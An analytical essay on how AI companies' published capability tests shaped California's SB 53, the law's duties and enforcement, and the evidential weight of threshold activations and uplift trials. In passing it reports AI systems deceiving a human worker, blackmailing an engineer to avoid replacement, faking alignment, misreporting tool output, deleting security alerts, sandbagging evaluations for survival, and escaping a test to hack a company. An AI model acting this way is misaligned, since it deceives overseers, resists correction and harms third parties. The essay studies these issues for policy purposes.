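Companies' published test results reached SB 53 mostly indirectly. They probably helped persuade California to pass a law but had little visible effect on what the law requires. Public documents make it possible to trace this because Governor Newsom asked for a study when he vetoed SB 1047, and Senator Wiener then built a new bill on it. The final study came out on June 17, 2025. Three weeks later, Wiener announced amendments to SB 53 that drew on the study's recommendations (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed the bill on September 29.

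### The findings in the California report

Bommasani and colleagues gave one section of the study to what had changed since the veto. It relies heavily on five statements that companies had made about their own models:

| Company and model | What the company reported | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2025 | "Medium" risk for weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and model autonomy | A rating on the company's own scale |
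| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A "substantial probability" that its next model might need stronger safeguards | A forecast |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | The model had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks, and a revision within months might reach the critical level | A test result and a forecast |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | The models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and later ones would soon cross that line | A judgement from test results and a forecast |
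| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | The company added the stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them | A precaution |

Three of the five statements are partly or wholly about models that did not exist yet. Google's critical level, for instance, describes a model that could cut the cost of a high-impact cyberattack at least tenfold, and Google thought only that a later version might reach that level. The section also gives almost no scores apart from o3's result against expert virologists, and it doesn't explain how the companies ran their tests. A legislator reading it would have learned that three leading developers were worried, but not how good their reasons were.

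The section also reports that Claude Opus 4 had helped users find biological knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, and source nuclear-grade uranium. Models from several companies had appeared to follow their training while pursuing other goals, and could often detect that they were being tested. Bommasani and colleagues considered these last two behaviours "currently benign", but a possible sign of future harm.

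The study's argument did not depend on the findings being conclusive. A few pages earlier, it describes the evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as unclear but growing, and cites the lack of conclusive evidence as a reason for rules that would produce more evidence. People could support a disclosure law whether they found the companies' statements alarming or vague.

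### What legislators read

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a July 16 hearing, opens with the evidence dilemma, quoting the passage from the international report that Bengio chaired. It also includes a statement from Wiener, who wrote that the California study had emphasised "the growing evidence for risk of severe harm", omitting the study's word "unclear".

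The committee issued a second analysis under the same title, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), for a hearing on September 11. By then Wiener no longer mentioned the evidence in his statement, and argued that the bill would keep California ahead in both innovation and responsible practice. The committee asked whether there was "an evidentiary basis to believe that such harms could occur". It answered with the study's advice to focus on marginal risk, then explained that a search engine might point someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model could guide that person in making a new one. The committee cited no test to support this claim, which is the central one about biological risk.

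The committee's separate passage on biological weapons relies on a classroom exercise at MIT. Within an hour, students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens and obtain protocols for making them. The committee reasonably said this suggested that chatbots "could lower barriers" to sensitive knowledge. But the exercise dates from 2023, before the veto, and it did not test whether anyone could carry out the protocols. The committee does not mention the newer biology findings, which Bommasani and colleagues called especially striking, and it cites o3 only for its performance in programming and reasoning.

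The committee's discussion of loss of control does include examples from companies' own test reports. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the model told a human worker during testing that it was a vision-impaired person, so that the worker would help it past a puzzle meant to block bots. In a test described in the Claude 4 system card, researchers told the model that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. According to the July analysis, the model "blackmailed the engineer", while the September one used the more cautious wording "indicated an intent to blackmail". The committee didn't mention the new biology safeguards covered in the same system card. Legislators therefore had published test results in front of them, though mostly not the ones that the governor's experts had stressed.

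Senator Scott Wiener's office came closer to citing the companies' findings in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release urging Newsom to sign the bill. The office quoted the study's sentence about "concerning capability jumps" in companies' own reporting and added in brackets that these companies included OpenAI and Anthropic, but it listed none of the individual results. The release came out a week after the legislature voted, so it can't have influenced that vote.

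### The Act's own reasons

The Act begins with findings that give the legislature's reasons for passing it. They mention no company, model or test result. Finding (o) comes closest, stating that the California study and testimony at legislative hearings "reflect the advances in AI model capabilities that could pose potential catastrophic risk". The companies' statements had contributed to the study's view of those advances, so the finding does link test results to the statute, but only in a very general way.

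The other findings mostly cite a lack of information as the reason to legislate. Finding (f) says that public trust would benefit from access to information about AI capabilities as companies study their own technology. Finding (k) says that legislation is needed to alert policymakers and the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems while sparing smaller companies. According to finding (l), the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them report consistently or sufficiently. Finding (m) says that prompt incident reports would help the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerged, and finding (n) says that smaller companies' models may also need legislation later.

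California therefore responded more to gaps in companies' disclosures than to the disclosures themselves. The legislature did not claim that any model could already cause a catastrophe. It didn't need to for a disclosure law, but such limited findings may make SB 53 a weak precedent for a strict rule.

### What the law requires

The Act's main duties depend on a developer's training compute and annual revenue. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later rounds of training. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

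Only large developers must publish the results of their risk assessments. A smaller frontier developer must publish details such as a new model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and must report critical safety incidents. The Act would not require it to publish a finding that its model could help make a pathogen.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets and assesses capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside testers and how it secures unreleased models against theft. The company must review the framework every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of the system card. The report summarises the company's assessments of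 catastrophic risk, their results and how outside evaluators were involved.

SB 53 doesn't prescribe a test or say which result would be too dangerous. The committee wrote in its September analysis that developers must explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

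Developers have 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this causes death or injury
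- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The last kind lets the state learn of a danger before anyone is hurt. For the others, somebody has to have suffered harm.

Large developers must send the same office summaries of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the office may show them only to staff with a specific need to know. The Act lets the office pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, but it doesn't list the summaries among the documents the office may pass on. Legislators may therefore know least about the most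 advanced models, which companies often use themselves before selling them.

SB 53 lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The grounds for redaction are reasonable, but the Act does not assign anyone to check routinely whether a redaction was necessary.

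### What the amendments removed

The bill was considerably stronger in the summer of 2025. The committee's two analyses and the signed Act show how it changed:

| Subject | Earlier versions, summer 2025 | Signed Act |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Assessments of internal use | Published on the company's website | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
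| Revenue test for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Outside testing | Disclose testers' access, their independence and any limits on what they could say | Summarise how far outside evaluators were involved |
| Releasing a model that would pose a catastrophic risk | Explain the reasons for the decision | No such explanation |
| Cyberattacks covered | Those a model conducts or assists | Those a model conducts without meaningful human oversight |
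| Loss of control that must be reported | If it causes death, injury or property damage | If it causes death or injury |

One change, however, broadened the definition of catastrophic harm by lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

Several of the cuts reduced the quality of the evidence that legislators would later receive. A company might report that outside experts had tested its model and found no serious danger. Under the July text, readers could have learned that the experts had only three days and needed the company's permission to publish, but the Act lets the company summarise their involvement without disclosing either fact. The Act also omits the July text's requirement that companies say how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments.

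The committee says legislators made these cuts "to address opposition concerns". It does not suggest that the models had turned out to be less dangerous.

The change to the cyberattack definition is especially hard to attribute to the published findings. Google's early warning for Gemini 2.5 Pro concerned a model that could significantly assist with attacks, and the July text covered such assistance. The signed Act's cyberattack clause covers only attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, so a model that made human hackers ten times as efficient could fall outside it. Legislators guided by the companies' findings would more likely have kept assistance in the definition.

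### Other explanations for the law

The governor's mandate for the study explains much of why he signed SB 53. Newsom had rejected SB 1047 partly because it lacked an empirical analysis, and he could hardly make the same complaint about a bill based on a study he had commissioned, even if that study had listed fewer alarming results. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) called the law "responsive to the recommendations in the report" and said that the federal government's failure to act made it particularly important. The study's three leaders added that the law "moves us towards" the principles of transparency and "trust but verify", but neither they nor the governor's staff cited a test result.

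The bill was also modest. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills and international approaches up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had gained little support, while those that mirrored industry practice had become law. SB 53 fits this pattern, since the companies listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) had published safety policies before the law took effect.

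Anthropic supported the bill for much the same reason. In a letter that the committee reprinted, the company said SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many competitors already followed, and would stop companies from cutting back their safety programmes to compete. Anthropic had issued two of the five warnings in the California study, but neither appears in the reprinted letter.

The opponents didn't dispute the warnings either. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued that small companies could also build dangerous models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They quoted the study's caution against thresholds based on a developer's size. This was a good objection, and legislators had just moved further from the study's advice by raising the revenue threshold. The groups also wanted fewer disclosures and 60 days for companies to correct violations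 without penalty. So their disagreement with Wiener was mostly about which companies to burden and how much, and better test results would not have settled it.

Meta spent 2025 urging Congress to override state AI laws, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), while Elon Musk's xAI took no public position on SB 53. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that SB 53 became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

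The votes don't help much in separating these causes. FastDemocracy's record of the bill's progress, *Artificial intelligence models*, shows that the Senate first passed SB 53 on May 28, before the final study came out. The vote was 37–0, but that version covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and had no transparency rules for developers. LegiScan's *CA SB53* shows that the Senate approved the final version 29–8. Support fell as more evidence was published, but the bill had also changed.

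The findings had a meaningful influence on SB 53 because they contributed to a study that gave the bill its structure and its credibility with the governor. But the content of the law follows existing industry practice and the bargaining of September 2025 much more closely than any test. None of these documents contains evidence that the bill would have failed without the findings, such as a legislator who changed sides after reading a system card. Legislators may have had reasons they never wrote down, and some may have heard about the tests at hearings or in private.

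### Compliance since January 2026

The Act took effect in January 2026. Companies have generally published the documents it calls for, though the quality varies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But it concluded that the frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

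Some companies have also separated their legal promises from their voluntary ones. According to the website TensorFeed, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. If courts accept this division, a company could make its most ambitious promises in a document that isn't enforceable under the Act.

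Even a single framework gives companies an incentive to promise little, because they can be penalised for failing to produce detailed assessments they have promised. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments for its latest models, including for loss of control, despite having committed to do so. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the allegation, which no court has upheld.

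Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance. Legislators removed audits from the bill that would have provided one starting in 2030.

A more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state did not think the hack met SB 53's reporting threshold. That fits the Act's wording if nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The earlier text, which also counted a loss of control that damaged property, might have covered the hack. Wiener called the choice of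 the narrower law a mistake. SB 53 was meant to give the state early warning, yet it evidently did not require a report of a very informative incident, though this doesn't show that SB 1047 would have prevented the hack.

The hack changed OpenAI's position on SB 53 after published findings had failed to. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had opposed the bill. In August, OpenAI said that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). OpenAI also had an obvious interest in appearing cooperative, since Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the hack that month. Still, it asked for a stronger law within weeks of the hack, whereas its own April 2025 warning about biological threats had not led it to support the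 bill.

Attorney General Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on September 29, and his department says it is also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). In November he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). SB 53 leaves companies' duties under other laws in place, so a suit over poor safeguards doesn't by itself show that SB 53 is enforceable. Under SB 53 alone, OpenAI would face a penalty of at most $1 million per violation.

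*Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, gives the most favourable account of the law's first year. They present the law as an answer to the evidence dilemma because it produces information for later policies, and call it "a critical first step". They say California must still strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, decide how detailed the frameworks should be, and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. The writers know the law unusually well but are not outsiders to it. Scott Singer was a lead writer of the 2025 California study, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of that study's leaders, has since joined Anthropic.

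### The reports due in January 2027

The legislature should soon get its first official evidence from the law. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report annually on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must report annually on whistleblowers' disclosures. Both reports will present anonymised, aggregated information. The Department of Technology's first report on whether to update the Act's definitions is due by the same date.

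The incident report may well be short, and it would leave out the Hugging Face hack if the state keeps to its reading of the threshold. None of the three reports has to summarise what companies' tests found or assess whether the tests were any good. Legislators who want to know that will have to read the companies' redacted transparency reports or ask someone else to read them.

Without waiting for this evidence, Bonta and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow AI development. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes the bill as setting "speed limits".

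## What it proves when a company says a capability threshold has been reached

In three prominent cases in 2025 and 2026, a developer announced that a model had reached a capability threshold, but said only that it could not rule out that the model could help someone build a weapon. People tend to conclude from such announcements that the model can. The study behind California's SB 53 cited the first of these cases as one reason for concern. How much weight an announcement deserves depends on the tests behind it and on how often the company would have made the same announcement about a harmless model.

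The thresholds below come from Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

| Activation | Threshold | What the company concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | The model can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" to get, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | It had not determined whether the model needed the safeguards |
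| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | The model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm" | It had no "definitive evidence" that the model could |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | It could not be certain that the model had this ability, or rule it out |

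### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic calls the safeguards it activated AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. They include filters that block a narrow range of information about weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model.

One of the tests behind the decision was a small uplift trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of five or more would add significant risk. The result was therefore in the acceptable range, but Anthropic thought it was too close to the 2.8 limit to rule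 out the need for ASL-3.

With so few participants, this was sensible. A score of 70% would have reached the 2.8 line, and that is within the range Anthropic gives for the group using Claude, 63% plus or minus 13 points. No model could have reached the upper line, a ratio of five, because the internet group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have scored only four times as much. The trial could therefore raise doubts about a model but could hardly have confirmed that it was dangerous. Every plan also contained critical failures, whether or not the participant had used Claude.

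The other results were mixed. On two long, computer-based virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as reassuring and one above 80% as a sign that the model needed ASL-3. Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other, with five attempts at each. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below the threshold of 27 and the previous model's 18. No model could design DNA fragments that would both assemble properly and get past DNA suppliers' screening. Deloitte's experts thought Claude Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process, although it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic withheld some thresholds and results as too sensitive to publish.

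Anthropic had planned the activation before it had these results. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to put enhanced protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not established that they were necessary. Its policy also requires the stronger safeguards whenever it has not determined that a model is far enough below the threshold. So a wide range of test results would probably have led to the same safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The tests did affect the decision about Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic assessed at the same time. People using it scored 1.7 times as high as the internet group, and Anthropic judged that it did not need ASL-3. Anthropic also said it might remove the protections from Claude Opus 4 if further testing showed that the model had not passed the threshold.

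### OpenAI's first two "High" ratings

ChatGPT agent could browse the web and carry out long tasks for a user. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that it performed much like earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI explained that its earlier models had already nearly reached the High threshold, and that several small improvements could together take a model past it.

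The agent did no better than earlier models on 350 virology troubleshooting questions. It scored below the median expert's 42% on written questions about faulty laboratory protocols. On a private test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, it beat the 63% scored by an expert at the 80th percentile, but not the 80% that experts reached by consensus.

OpenAI also gave a version of the agent without safeguards to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. SecureBio asked it ten very hard questions that depend on searching the scientific literature, and it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. In another test, the agent couldn't get a biological design program to run, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's. Seven experts who spent several hours with the agent thought it could help graduate students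 considerably, but that some of its mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT agent helped novices answer questions about producing anthrax or the poison abrin. The participants, who had science backgrounds outside biology, answered once with ordinary search tools and once with the agent. With the agent, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on abrin and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on anthrax, and OpenAI concluded that it had no large effect. But the participants used a near-final version of the product, which was built to refuse such questions, so the result reflects the safeguards and doesn't show what the model could do without them.

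After that, High became the normal biological rating for OpenAI's leading models. OpenAI applied it to the reasoning version of GPT-5, and by February 2026 it was describing GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology "like other recent models". Because nearly every new model receives this rating, it provides little information about any one of them.

GPT-5.3-Codex's cybersecurity rating was new and had more evidence behind it. OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each took three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. OpenAI has a test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex, a model designed for programming, was the first to pass all three tests. It only matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional-level hacking puzzles. On CVE-Bench, which requires a model to find and exploit real flaws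 in web applications, it succeeded 90% of the time, up from 87%. In the Cyber Range, a set of 15 attack scenarios on simulated networks, it solved 12, up from eight.

The Cyber Range result is the most impressive of these. In one scenario, the model detected that a server was running a modified program, found a copy of the program, identified its weakness and took over the server. Earlier models needed hints to do this. In another, it found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left in a log and used the key to delete the security alerts its attack had triggered.

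The CVE-Bench result is much less convincing. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough, and CVE-Bench is the test of consistency. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so a gain of three percentage points is about three more successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be luck.

OpenAI says in its system card that a model can pass all three tests without being High, partly because the simulated networks have no defenders who might notice an attack and interrupt it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful in a post reported by Fortune (2026), which called GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Legislators are more likely to have seen the post than the system card.

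### What "better than 94% of virologists" means

The claim that o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed and both companies use. Its questions combine text with images and test practical troubleshooting of virology experiments. In the version Anthropic uses, each question comes with several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true statements and no false ones.

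*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts set the human baseline on tests of this kind. The experts had not seen the questions before, spent 15 to 30 minutes on each, and could use any resource except colleagues and language models. They averaged 22.1% on the virology test.

That score is low partly because a question counts as correct only if every statement in it is judged correctly. If each question has six statements and someone judges each one correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others, they will get the whole question right only about 22% of the time. Someone who judges 91% of the statements correctly will score about 57%, which is roughly what Claude Mythos Preview scored in 2026, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests. A moderate advantage in knowledge can therefore produce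 a very large gap in scores.

The 94% figure means that o3 did better than 94% of the experts, even on questions in their own specialties, not that it was right 94% of the time. Still, someone with a well-described virology problem would probably have got better written advice from o3 than from most virologists who could not consult each other.

A test like this is most useful while models are failing it, because a low score gives some reassurance. Anthropic set its threshold at the experts' average. By May 2025 even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed that threshold, so the company considered the test saturated.

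### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on whether such advice helps novices in the laboratory comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants in both groups worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

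Using a harmless virus, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. The researchers who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. AI users did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, though a gap this size could be due to chance. They also got further through the procedures, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

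This result surprised people. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the central tasks. METR (2026), in an account by one of the trial's authors, reports that several people somewhat lowered their estimates of the risk.

But the trial does not show that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out some of the work an attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The models are now old, and Hong and colleagues caution against using the result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

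### Why a test score and human uplift can diverge

Zhang and colleagues ran a study at about the same time and found something that looks quite different. Their participants, who were also novices, answered difficult biology questions and did design tasks on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests for which there was an expert score. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), an essay comparing the two studies, calls them the most rigorous attempts yet to measure this risk. (Zhang and colleagues had only 57 participants, ten of whom did the written and multiple-choice questions.)

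Both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, among other models, so differences in the models' knowledge are unlikely to explain the gap. But the tasks were different. A person answering a question on a screen can copy a good answer from a chatbot, while a person growing cells has to keep them free of contamination and see whether they look healthy. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' study rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy after watching somebody do it.

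Novices also struggle to get good advice out of a model and to recognise bad advice. Virologists wrote the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, using the right technical terms and including the details that matter. A beginner may not know which details matter. In the laboratory trial, models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Even on the computer tasks, models working alone often beat novices who were using them.

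If the internet already lets novices do a task fairly well, a model could outperform every expert and still add little marginal risk.

Uplift studies can also underestimate what a model makes possible. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. A determined attacker might practise longer, and others might build tools that make a model easier to use. However, people who used AI more in the trial did not do noticeably better at growing cells.

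Even a large uplift in lab skill would not increase the danger by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This is only their judgement, but they took account of what an attacker needs besides lab skill.

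### How far an activation should move a legislator

When a company activates its safeguards for a model, that can be weak evidence that the model is dangerous, especially if the company is cautious. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a company activates its safeguards for 80% of the dangerous models, or 40, and 20% of the harmless ones, or 190. Of these 230 activations, about 17% involve a dangerous model. If the company is more cautious and activates its safeguards for 60% of the harmless models, there are 610 activations, and only 6.6% involve a dangerous model.

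| Share of harmless models that trigger an activation | Probability of danger after an activation | Probability of danger without one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.4% | 1.3% |
| 60% | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 5% | 5% |

In the earlier example of a rule that cost 1 unit and prevented half of a 30-unit harm, the rule was worth having if the probability of danger was above 6.7%. An activation by the first company puts the probability well above that level, and one by the second leaves it just below. An activation justifies the rule only if the company activates for fewer than about 59% of harmless models. At 80%, the company activates as often for harmless models as for dangerous ones, so legislators learn nothing from an activation.

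The size of the update also affects which rule to choose. The lighter rule in that example, which cost 0.2 units and prevented a third of the harm, is worthwhile at any probability above 2%, so either activation would support it. The stricter rule does better than the lighter one only above 16%, and the first company's activation puts the probability just over that.

Nobody knows the real percentages, because nobody knows which of the released models were dangerous, but the documents give some clues. Anthropic planned the activation of its safeguards in advance and applies them whenever it can't rule out the need for them, so it would probably apply them to many harmless models. It decided differently about Claude Sonnet 4, which suggests that it wouldn't apply them to all harmless models. OpenAI's biological rating followed a small improvement on tests that earlier models had already done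 well on, which also suggests a high rate of false alarms. Its cyber rating is probably better evidence, because OpenAI had three tests with pass marks and earlier models had failed at least one of them.

NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence and recommended the practice to other developers. This is good advice for preventing harm, but if more developers follow it, they will activate safeguards for more harmless models, so each activation will be weaker evidence of danger. Legislators should not want companies to wait for certainty just to make their announcements more informative, because they can ask for the test results instead.

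The same method shows how much a null result should lower a legislator's estimate of the probability that a model is dangerous. If "dangerous" means that the model doubles a novice's odds of completing the central laboratory tasks, Hong and colleagues' trial had about a 64% chance of missing the effect. A trial of a harmless model would find nothing about 95% of the time. A legislator who started at 5% should therefore lower the estimate only to about 3.4%. If "dangerous" means tripling the odds, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, the estimate should fall to 1.5%.

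### How reliable the companies' findings are

Companies write their own thresholds and can change them. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused the company of retreating from earlier promises as it was preparing to release Claude Opus 4. The tests change too, often for good reasons. OpenAI has replaced its hacking puzzles with harder ones and keeps adding scenarios to the Cyber Range. Four of the 15 scenarios for GPT-5.3-Codex were new. The model solved ten of the 11 older ones, while GPT-5.2-Codex solved eight, a smaller improvement than the one in the headline figures. When the test and the model both change, legislators need to see old models' scores on the new test, as OpenAI provided here.

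Companies have no common standard for these tests. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven leading developers and found a human uplift trial only at Anthropic. Even results on the same questions can be hard to compare. In July 2025 OpenAI gave the average human score on its 350 virology questions as 40%, but in February 2026 it gave the median expert's score on what seems to be the same set as 22.1%. The difference may come from how it scored the answers, but a model that scored 35% would be below the first baseline and well above the second.

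Another problem is how to handle refusals. OpenAI counts a refusal in a biology test as a success when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that refusals don't hide an ability. Anthropic tries to avoid refusals by testing versions without safeguards. Zhang and colleagues scored refusals as zero on one of their tasks. A model that refused often could therefore look very capable or quite incapable, depending on how the testers handled refusals.

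More basically, the tests may measure the wrong thing. Soon after the Claude Opus 4 activation, Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined whether company tests capture an amateur's chance of developing a bioweapon. Hong and colleagues cite them in arguing that existing benchmarks leave out hands-on skill. Anthropic says that it is not sure how uplift in a test translates into the real world, and that experts disagree about how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is.

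A model may also do badly on purpose. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested GPT-5.3-Codex, found that the model sometimes underperformed on questions about its abilities in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment. This makes a reassuring result less reliable. In the calculation above, suppose a company that activates for 20% of harmless models catches only half of the dangerous ones, because some hide their abilities. The probability of danger when the company does not activate is then 3.2% instead of 1.3%.

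Commercial motives could lead a company to overstate or understate a model's capabilities. A High cyber rating can attract customers who want a model that is very good at finding security flaws, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a programme giving approved defenders access to these abilities. But Anthropic's filters need extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, and a company that has to build safeguards first may release its model later. A decision to activate safeguards is therefore more believable than an executive's warning, which has none of these drawbacks. The risk of understatement is probably greatest when a result is borderline and the safeguards aren't ready, because the company then has both a reason to decide that the model is below the threshold and the discretion to do so.

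### What outside replication adds

Outside testers have already found things that make the companies' conclusions look less certain. OpenAI asked the security company Irregular to test GPT-5.3-Codex, and the model solved none of the challenges in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which requires long attacks with several stages under realistic constraints. Irregular also compared it with GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model that OpenAI had not rated High in cybersecurity:

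| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated attacks on networks | 86% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 72% | 80% |
| Avoiding detection | 53% | 53% |

The older model did at least as well in every category. Irregular ran the two models with different software, which may explain some of the gap. But someone who saw only these results would not have guessed that OpenAI had just rated the newer model High for the first time.

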